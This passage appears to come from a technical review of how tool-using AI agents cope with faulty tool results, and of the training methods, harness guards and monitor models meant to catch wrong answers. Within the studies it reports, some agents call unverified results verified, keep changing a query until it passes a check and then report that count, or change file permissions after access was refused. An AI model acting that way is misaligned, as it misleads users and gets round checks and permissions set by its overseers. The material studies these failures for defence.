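Checking can even lower the score. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, give a successful attempt 1 point, minus 0.02 for each turn after the twelfth. Suppose that a check takes one such turn, catches 60% of wrong results, and always leads to a repair. If 5% of results are wrong, the check gains 0.03 points on average and costs 0.02. If fewer than about 3.3% are wrong, the agent scores higher by never checking. (Failed attempts can earn up to 0.3 points, which raises this threshold to at most 4.8%.)

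Learning from examples has the same problem if the examples contain no tool failures. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) compared four untrained models with versions trained only on successful runs. For Qwen 2.5 14B, this training raised task success from 38% to 60%, but the share of tool failures the model recovered from fell from 38% to 33%. Only Llama 3.1 8B became much better at recovering (from 22% to 49%).

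### Learning from one's own mistakes

Luo and colleagues' training method is a form of distillation, in which a smaller model, the student, learns from the output of a stronger one, the teacher. In ordinary distillation, the teacher solves the whole task and the student learns to imitate the record. The student therefore only sees checks of the teacher's solutions, which contain different errors from its own. Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation (SCVD) starts from the student's solution instead:

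1. The student works on a task in a terminal until it has a complete solution, which may be right or wrong.
2. The teacher, GLM-5.2, takes over with the same conversation and the same files. A temporary instruction tells it to check the solution, repair any defect and check again.
3. The task's official tests run on the final result, and the researchers keep the run only if it passes.
4. The researchers delete the temporary instruction, so that the student learns to check without it.
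5. The student trains on the combined record, but only the teacher's part counts towards the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce.

For one run, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t \ge t_c} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x, h_t)$$

where *t*<sub>c</sub> is the step at which the teacher takes over, *a*ₜ is the teacher's action at step *t*, *x* is the task and *h*ₜ is everything that happened before that step. The student model, π<sub>θ</sub>, learns to make the teacher's actions more probable. Its own earlier work is part of *h*ₜ, so it learns how to respond to its mistakes without learning to repeat them. If its solution was already right, the teacher's part shows how to check it and stop.

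Luo and colleagues illustrate the behaviour they want with a script that waits for a database to start. The agent's script splits the database's address into parts and mistakes "db:5432", the computer's name and port, for the database's name. A test with an explicit port exposes the error. The agent then replaces the faulty code and checks that the script still waits correctly and runs the command that follows.

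The researchers trained three Qwen3.5 models on about 7,500 tasks each, using the same tasks for both kinds of distillation. The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over three runs. SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix reported bugs in Python projects, differs from the training tasks.

| Benchmark and model | Before training | Ordinary distillation | SCVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.1, 9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
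| TerminalBench 2.1, 27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| TerminalBench 2.1, 35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 9B | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 27B | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35B-A3B | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

On the terminal tasks, SCVD scored 9.74 to 16.85 percentage points higher than the untrained models and 4.49 to 8.61 points higher than ordinary distillation. On the unfamiliar tasks in SWE-bench Verified, ordinary distillation lowered scores substantially, while SCVD had a small effect, ranging from −2.2 to +4.3 points.

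Better checking accounts for only part of the improvement. On average, 5.5 points of the gain came from better first solutions and 7.2 from the checks and repairs that followed. The 7.2 points combine finding errors with repairing them, so they don't show which of the two improved. The better first solutions are surprising, because the training loss covered only the teacher's checks and repairs. The trained models turned a right solution into a wrong one in under 2% of runs, so training didn't make them overcorrect.

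In another test, the 9B model solved 33.3% of tasks when the first solutions in its training data were its own, and 29.2% when they came from the teacher. Solutions from the two other Qwen3.5 models gave results in between, but scores varied by several points between runs, so the ranking is uncertain.

On tasks that all versions could solve, agents trained with SCVD took 12% to 36% fewer turns but wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text. They still used slightly to moderately fewer tokens in total, because fewer turns meant rereading the conversation fewer times.

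The tools worked normally throughout, so these results concern the agent's own errors. SCVD could be adapted to silent faults by letting the teacher take over after a wrong tool result. However, SCVD keeps only successful runs. If no tool can supply the right figure, the best answer is to abstain, and a test that requires the figure would reject that run.

### Practising with faulty tools

Reinforcement learning can directly reward agents for recovering from faults if the training environment contains them. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, made some tool calls fail and altered other results by cutting them short, adding irrelevant details or replacing them with misleading information. They also made some simulated users vague or inconsistent. Training began without faults. Whenever the success rates with and without a kind of fault differed by less than five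 percentage points, the program made that fault more severe and more common, up to half of all attempts.

The program scored faulty and fault-free attempts separately. An attempt with reward *r* counted as good or bad according to

$$\hat{A} = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its own group. Without this separation, most attempts with faulty tools would count as bad simply because the task was harder, and the model would learn little about which reactions to a fault work best.

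On a benchmark with faults, two Qwen3 models trained this way solved 1.3 to 7.0 percentage points more tasks in six domains than the same models trained with the same algorithm but without faults. Ordinary reinforcement learning also helped. In the retail domain, it raised the smaller model's score from 24.1% to 31.8%, and training with faults raised it further to 36.4%. More skilled agents apparently cope better with faults even if they never practised with any. The researchers also report gains on benchmarks without faults.

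According to a comparison by Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, the training method and the benchmark cover the same five kinds of tool fault, including timeouts and wrong values, so the benchmark does not test agents on unseen kinds of fault.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues simulated nine kinds of fault, six that came with an error message and three that were silent. The silent ones emptied important fields, returned outdated values, or changed numbers by 10% to 25%. Each tool call worked correctly 60% of the time. In some tasks, the agent could recover by repeating the call. In others, the harness blocked one tool for the whole task, so the agent had to switch to another. In the rest, it blocked every useful tool, so the agent was supposed to hand the task to a human.

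The model, Qwen3 4B, also received a block of text in its prompt. It listed how often earlier runs had recovered from each error with each tool, which other tools could replace it, and rules such as retrying at least once. The table shows the share of customer service tasks solved, by type of fault:

| Fault | Untrained model | With the recovery text | With the recovery text and training |
|---|---|---|---|
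| Timeout (error message) | 12.4% | 32.5% | 38.1% |
| Emptied fields (silent) | 20.6% | 29.1% | 33.6% |
| Outdated values (silent) | 28.9% | 31.6% | 37.0% |
| Numbers off by 10–25% (silent) | 33.8% | 29.2% | 39.8% |

The recovery text helped a lot when the agent could see from an error message which advice applied. It did harm when numbers were slightly wrong, but training made up for that. Across all faults, on 402 tasks the model had not seen, success rose from 20.1% to 36.9% with the recovery text alone, to 26.4% with training alone, and to 40.8% with both.

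The silent faults in this study behave mostly like one-time faults, because the simulator draws a new fault, or none, at each call. An agent could learn to repeat calls and still be unable to detect a persistent fault. An agent can also succeed at a task without noticing the fault, since some wrong values don't affect the outcome.

The habit barely transferred to other kinds of task. Without the recovery text, the model trained on retail tasks gained 2.7 points on airline tasks, 1.5 on general function calls and 0.9 on telecom tasks. The telecom gain is within the noise, and each figure comes from a single training run.

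With reliable tools, the trained agent did about as well as the untrained model. It solved 63.9% of tasks with the recovery text, while the untrained model solved 64.3% without it. The trained agent used about 20% more tokens on those tasks, nearly all because of the recovery text. It's unclear whether it learned to give up at the right time. The share of runs in which it handed the task to a human rose from 23.7% to 33.3% during training, after the researchers introduced impossible tasks. They gave no reward for stopping correctly because they feared agents would learn to stop too soon, and they don't claim the agent learned when to stop.

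Too many faults can also disrupt training. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters learned about equally well when up to 5% of its tool calls failed at random, but a 10% failure rate made training slower and less stable. This may be why both teams that used higher fault rates mixed in fault-free attempts and began with milder faults.

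### Examples of recovery

Vuddanti and colleagues trained agents on examples instead of rewards. They took recorded runs, inserted tool failures, and had GPT-5 rewrite each run from the point of failure with a suitable recovery. They fine-tuned four models on more than 50,000 such runs, giving extra weight to the recovery steps. When a tool fails during use, the system also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and applies the recovery used for that failure.

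Gemma 3 12B's recovery rate after failures rose from 24% to 90%, but the trained model reached 61% without the stored examples. Removing the examples lowered the other three models' rates by 15 to 31 percentage points. Training helped, but much of the improvement came from looking up the examples. A silent fault wouldn't trigger that lookup, which starts from an error.

The evidence that the skill extends to new errors is weak. The paper describes a separate test with errors that don't appear in the stored examples, but for all four models, the recovery rates it reports for that test match those in its main results. GPT-5 also wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the answers, so a misjudgment about what counts as a good recovery could pass through all three steps.

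Yang and colleagues trained models specifically to resist wrong search results, and gained much less. They used four approaches: fine-tuning on successful runs with correct results, the same with added examples of resisting wrong results, direct preference optimization (DPO), and a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. DPO shows the model two responses to the same wrong result and trains it to prefer the one that resists. GRPO rewarded right answers whether the search results were correct or not. The table gives accuracy with correct results, then adoption of confusable wrong values:

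| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuning with resistance examples | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 92.8% / 83.1% | 90.7% / 78.6% | 91.1% / 78.4% | 92.1% / 80.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 94.5% / 68.8% | 85.6% / 78.6% | 93.8% / 67.4% | 94.7% / 71.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.5% / 67.2% | 91.9% / 71.6% | 95.2% / 66.1% | 95.5% / 68.1% |

Only DPO lowered adoption for all three models, by at most 4.7 points, which is less than the "verify" prompt achieved on average across six models. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy in every case when tool results were correct. For GPT-OSS and Gemma, the version with resistance examples also raised adoption, so these models became worse at the task whether the results were right or wrong, rather than too distrustful. A fifth approach, on-policy distillation, resembles SCVD and lets a teacher guide a student on text the student writes. With Gemma 4 12B, it raised adoption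 and lowered accuracy.

Agents may have little to learn from this test because it uses one fixed false value for each question, so searching again would mostly return the same value. An agent could reject that value only by trusting its memory, which is a bad habit for questions whose answers change. A coding agent, by contrast, can run a software test that exposes its error.

### Training a model to refuse

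Dip and colleagues tried a more modest goal, which was to teach a small model to answer "cannot be determined" when their harness warned it that a count had failed the consistency check. They trained Phi-4-mini on a single fault, an API that ignores the last filter, and tested it on five others. They also trained versions to work out the right count themselves:

| Phi-4-mini | Wrong answers, fault from training | Wrong answers, unseen faults | Correct answers, no fault |
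|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 100% | 73.3% | 86.7% |
| Fine-tuned to refuse | 0% | 6.7% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned to repair | 0% | 45.3% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0% | 28.7% | 100% |

Learning to refuse carried over to unseen faults, but learning to repair did not, because the right repair depends on the fault. The model applied the repair it had learned and gave confident wrong answers. The same happened with Mistral 7B, which was wrong 8.7% of the time on unseen faults after learning to refuse and 42.0% of the time after learning to repair.

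The model that learned to refuse still needs the harness to run the check and show it the result. When an API returned wrong counts that were consistent with each other, the check passed and the model reported the wrong count every time. The model scored perfectly when there were no faults because the harness gave it no warning to act on. The training therefore taught the model to act on a check's result, which many larger models fail to do, but did not teach it to do the checking itself.

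### Steering the model from inside

Yang and colleagues also tried activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations, the values it computes while processing text. They first tested whether simple classifiers could tell from the activations if a calculator result was correct. The classifiers did so almost perfectly in three models, scoring 0.993 to 1.000, where 0.5 is chance. The activations therefore contained information about the error even when the models passed the wrong number on. But the test covered only arithmetic, where a model can estimate the answer itself, so it doesn't show that activations would also differ when a tool returns a figure for the wrong town.

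The researchers took the average difference between the activations in the two cases and added it to the model's activations while it wrote its answers to 100 new problems. The models then generally adopted fewer wrong numbers. At a low strength, Qwen3 30B also answered more problems correctly when the tool was wrong, and lost no accuracy when the tool was right. GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 4 31B adopted fewer wrong numbers without a similar gain in accuracy, so they often rejected the tool's answer without finding the right one. At the highest strength, all three models lost accuracy even when the tool was right.

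## What happens after a check fails

An agent that rejects a wrong result still needs something to report instead, and many agents never look for a replacement. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines runs in which a mistake eventually led to a visible failure. In 68 of them (72%), the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure appeared. Agents acted on that evidence in 7 runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but changed nothing in 19. One agent whose job was to verify results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

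Agents responded in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan. None of these responses removed the mistake completely, and only 4 removed part of it. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the wrong belief behind it, so the problem came back in another form. The sample leaves out runs where an early response prevented the failure, so agents probably do somewhat better overall. Other agents look further and are misled again. Tao and Yin saw this in 101 runs, where agents checked a result and still adopted the wrong answer.

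### Warning the agent or withholding the number

Dip and colleagues tested how much of the decision to leave to the agent. Seven open-weight models had to count how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The API returned only the count, so the agents couldn't inspect the records. In the faulty runs, one of six persistent faults affected every call, for example by ignoring a filter or joining the conditions with "or". Except in the first two rows of the table, the harness tested each count with the count identity:

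| Set-up | Wrong | Correct | No number given | Correct when there was no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Blind retry (every call sent twice, second result used) | 74.4% | 17.3% | 8.3% | 88.3% |
| Warning that the count failed the check | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warning, plus permission to abstain | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| Harness withholds the count | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

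The agents noticed the warning. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 in fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. They gave the number anyway, apparently because they assumed they had to give one. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" helped some models more than others, leaving between 0% and 59% of answers wrong. The same prompt without the check left 73.3% wrong, so permission to abstain helps only if the agent has evidence that something is wrong.

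Blocking bad results also depends on having the evidence to detect them. When a separate judge model saw only the API's response, 70.8% of answers were wrong, even though the harness blocked every count the judge distrusted. When the judge also saw the results of the extra queries, blocking cut wrong answers to 6.1%, but presenting the same verdicts only as advice left 71.2% wrong.

SilentGuard withholds a count in three steps:

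1. If a count fails the check, the harness repeats the call once and releases the new result only if it passes.
2. If that fails too, the harness removes the count from the response. It tells the agent to query differently or answer that the count cannot be determined.
3. If the agent still answers with a count that hasn't passed, the harness rejects the answer up to twice, then records "cannot be determined" itself.

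The harness also requires the reported count to come from a query with at least as many conditions as any other query in the run. Without this rule, an agent could drop a condition, get a count that passes the check, and report it as the answer to the original question. The harness removes the failed number as well. In a variant that left it visible, 8.8% of all answers were wrong, as were 24.8% of one model's answers. About half of those wrong answers came from agents that kept changing the query until it passed and then reported the resulting count.

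The researchers ran some of the same set-ups on three GPT-5.6 models. Each cell gives wrong answers under faults, then correct answers without a fault:

| Set-up | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 89.4% / 98.6% | 62.3% / 93.1% | 59.0% / 84.7% |
| Agent runs the check itself | 2.5% / 29.2% | 3.9% / 15.3% | 6.9% / 16.7% |
| Warning | 11.3% / 77.8% | 53.9% / 68.1% | 63.2% / 69.4% |
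| Warning, plus permission to abstain | 2.3% / 86.1% | 35.9% / 76.4% | 45.1% / 73.6% |
| Harness withholds the count | 0.0% / 100.0% | 0.2% / 98.6% | 1.4% / 95.8% |

When the models were told to run the count identity themselves, they gave few wrong answers, but their accuracy on fault-free tasks fell by about 70 to 80 percentage points. Dip and colleagues suspect that the models mostly refused to give a number. A warning was enough for Sol but did not help Luna, so an operator who relies on warnings would have to test each new model.

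### The price of abstaining

SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mainly by giving no answer, and it rarely finds the right one. Under faults, the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Most of the lost answers probably came from the fault in which the API drops the word "not", where the harness withholds a correct count.

Agents recover far more often when the harness shows them what to fix. In tests on nine public APIs, agents worked from documentation with one filter name slightly wrong. Without a guard, 89.8% of answers were wrong and 3.5% were correct. With SilentGuard, 21.3% were wrong and 69.5% were correct, because the harness rejected the unknown name and returned the list of valid ones. Checking requests against that list worked just as well without SilentGuard's other checks.

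In another test, the filter's name was right but the documentation gave the wrong date format. The harness could detect that the filter had no effect, but not the cause. Wrong answers fell from 97.1% to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct, while the researchers had predicted at least 50%.

A method that abstains needs two measures. Coverage is the share of questions that get an answer, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Let *q* be the share of questions affected by a fault, *a*₀ and *a*₁ the shares answered without and with a fault, and *w*₀ and *w*₁ the corresponding shares answered wrongly. Then

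$$\text{coverage} = (1-q)\,a_0 + q\,a_1, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{(1-q)\,w_0 + q\,w_1}{\text{coverage}}$$

An agent could reach zero risk by never answering, so neither number is much use alone. Dip and colleagues calculated both for a mix in which faults affect a quarter of the questions. For 1,000 questions, their results come to roughly:

| Set-up | Coverage | Risk | Correct | Wrong | No number given |
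|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 90% | 24.6% | 680 | 220 | 100 |
| Harness withholds the count | 67% | 3.3% | 650 | 20 | 330 |
| Harness repairs the count | 80% | 3.9% | 770 | 30 | 200 |

Withholding answers avoids about 200 wrong ones but also loses about 30 right ones. This is worthwhile for most purposes, though a user who needs a number gets none a third of the time. The checks also roughly double the time per faulty run, from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds.

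### Repairs that only look verified

On these figures, automatic repair looks better than withholding. When a count fails the check, the harness recalculates it by other routes and shows the new number only if it passes its own check. With this repair, 57.3% of answers on the six original fault types were correct and 3.0% were wrong. So the right number was often available, but agents seldom found it when the harness withheld their count.

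But the researchers had designed the repairs with those faults in mind. On the six fault types they wrote later, the unguarded API returned 132 wrong counts in 216 tasks. Repair left 102 wrong counts, and withholding left 53. The harness had marked 49 of the 102 as verified, so a user couldn't tell them from correct counts.

The worst case was a database in which one part didn't respond in time. Counts were wrong in 20 of 36 tasks before repair and in 34 after. Repair had replaced correct counts with wrong ones, probably because the recounts also missed records and agreed with each other. Repair corrected all 9 wrong counts caused by another new fault, in which paging skips records with tied values.

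The choice depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one costs λ points. Withholding scores higher than another method if λ exceeds

$$\lambda^* = \frac{c_{\text{other}} - c_{\text{withhold}}}{w_{\text{other}} - w_{\text{withhold}}}$$

where *c* and *w* are the shares of correct and wrong answers under faults. Compared with no guard, the threshold is (16.4 − 2.4) / (74.0 − 1.7), or about 0.2. Compared with repair, it is about 44 on the familiar faults and 0.8 on the new ones. Repair is therefore the better choice for a fault that the developer understands and can test for. If the cause is unknown, withholding is safer unless wrong answers do little harm.

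### When a retry is enough

Blind retry did nothing for the persistent faults in the counting tasks, but it beat SilentGuard on short ones. The researchers compared them on ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step workflows, where no exact check was available. SilentGuard repeated a call only if the result broke a learned rule, and otherwise just warned the agent. The table shows the share of workflows completed:

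| Set-up | Fault on the first call | Fault on the first two calls | Fault on every call |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic retry | 39.9% | 32.5% | 25.6% |
| Blind retry | 60.4% | 56.0% | 27.0% |
| SilentGuard | 47.6% | 46.4% | 24.4% |

Blind retry doesn't depend on a check detecting the fault, but it can repeat actions that should happen only once. It repeated 2.36 bookings, payments or messages per workflow, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard. A harness could avoid most of this harm by retrying only calls that read data.

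### Only as good as the fallback

After rejecting a result, an agent often has only its own memory to rely on. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how useful that memory is. They kept the agent, the prompt and the list of actions the same and varied only what the tool returned. The tool returned proper evidence in one condition, no evidence in another, and misleading evidence on every call in a third. For web-style searches, the misleading evidence was paragraphs from the wrong pages.

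| Task and model | Proper evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needing several documents, Qwen2.5 7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| The same questions, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Checking factual claims, Qwen2.5 7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| School mathematics with a calculator, Qwen2.5 7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

The first two rows give F1, which scores the answer's word overlap with the correct one from 0 to 100. The others give the percentage of correct answers. In every row, the agent did worse with misleading evidence than with none. The scores may exaggerate how much the agents relied on what they read, since GPT-4o used 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps on average and may often have run out while still searching. The models are also old. When only the first search was misleading and later ones worked normally, Qwen's score recovered to 39.1.

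Zhang and colleagues then added a filter that ran each query twice and passed on the result only if the two versions shared at least half of their words. Otherwise, the agent read that the search had found nothing. The filter let no misleading results through. But when 70% of results were misleading, it passed only 8% of all results, although 30% were correct, so it also discarded most of the good evidence. That 8% is about the share expected if it accepted results only when both versions happened to be correct.

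At that rate of misleading results, the filter raised Qwen's score by 5.9 points and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by 4.8. Qwen also knew more without evidence, scoring 22.3 to Llama's 2.9. The same pattern appeared within Qwen's results. The filter raised success by 50 percentage points on the 60 questions that Qwen could answer without evidence, and success fell by 5.4 points on the other 240, a drop that could be due to chance. The 50-point gain is partly built in, because rejecting the evidence puts the agent back in the no-evidence condition that the researchers used to sort the questions.

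A model's memory is almost useless as a fallback for one town's water use in June, so rejecting the tool's figure of 405,000 cubic metres helps only if the agent can consult another source or is willing to give no answer.

### A monitor that sends answers back

Kaynar and colleagues tried a middle course between advising the agent and overruling it. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, watched four weaker or cheaper agents as they worked. Once a tool had reported an error, it could give the agent instructions after each step, up to five times per run. Before the agent's final answer went out, a program and then the monitor checked it:

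- If the answer is a sum, count or average, the program calculates it again from the rows that the agent retrieved.
- Otherwise, the program looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs, and objects if none of them appears there.
- If the answer contains no value to check, the program asks the agent to restate its result.
- The monitor model judges only whether the answer addresses the question that the user asked.

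Each objection comes with an instruction, and the agent may revise its answer once. The researchers left most of the checking to code because an earlier version, which only asked the monitor whether the answer was made up, often objected to correct answers. Of its 118 objections, 46 concerned wrong answers and 39 concerned correct ones.

In runs with tool faults, the share of correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and the share of fabrications (answers that assert a wrong or unsupported value) fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The two Llama models improved most, one from 19% to 39% correct and the other from 33% to 55%. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less, but its share of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points. The monitor was stronger than any of the agents, so part of the gain may come from its advice on how to proceed. It also added 6.4 model calls to runs that averaged 11 steps.

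Most faults in this study came with an error message, but truncated data did not. For that fault, the monitor cut fabrications only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with truncated data because only an error could trigger it. The final check couldn't help much either, since a sum of half the rows matches the half that the agent received. A prompt telling agents never to make up a value lowered fabrications from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but not for truncated data, where agents didn't know that anything was missing.

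### Retry, switch, abstain, tell the user or stop

Suppose that the water database has returned 405,000 cubic metres for households and the count identity has failed. The agent has five options, some of which it can combine:

| Choice | In the water example | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | Send the household query once more | The fault may be gone at the next call | A persistent fault returns 405,000 again |
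| Switch source | Add up the individual accounts, or ask the billing company | The fault persists and another route exists | The new route shares the fault |
| Abstain | Answer that household use could not be determined | No trustworthy route is left | The user gets no number, perhaps needlessly |
| Tell the user | Report 405,000 as the likely total for all customers, and explain the problem | Part of the result is still useful | The user overlooks the explanation |
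| Stop | Hold back the bulletin until a person has looked | The next action is hard to undo | The delay may cost more than the error |

Retrying once is usually a reasonable first step for a query that only reads data, and SilentGuard's harness does this automatically. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor recommends one or two retries after a timeout or a locked database, one after garbled or partial data, and none when access is denied. Without such limits, agents can get stuck. After a silent fault, Kraishan's agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 22.2% of runs, though they nearly always changed the inputs.

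Switching approaches is harder because the agent has to change its plan. When Kraishan removed a tool, agents reached the expected end state in 39.9% of runs, compared with 63.3% agreement between two fault-free runs of the same task. Of the four faults tested, only this one clearly lowered recovery. Kaynar and colleagues let agents change a file's permissions after the system had refused access. DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama 3.1 8B's reached only 4.2%. In a real company, however, someone may have set those permissions on purpose, so an agent should usually ask before changing them.

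Abstaining works best when the agent also tells the user what it found, because "could not be determined" alone leaves the user unsure what to do next. The agent could say that the household filter seems to have no effect, that the accounts are not accessible, and that household use cannot exceed the 405,000 total if that total is right. The utility can then repair the filter.

If the agent was going to act on the figure, for example by sending out bills, it should stop before that step even if it has already told the user about the problem. The user may not read the warning until the next morning, after the bills have gone out.
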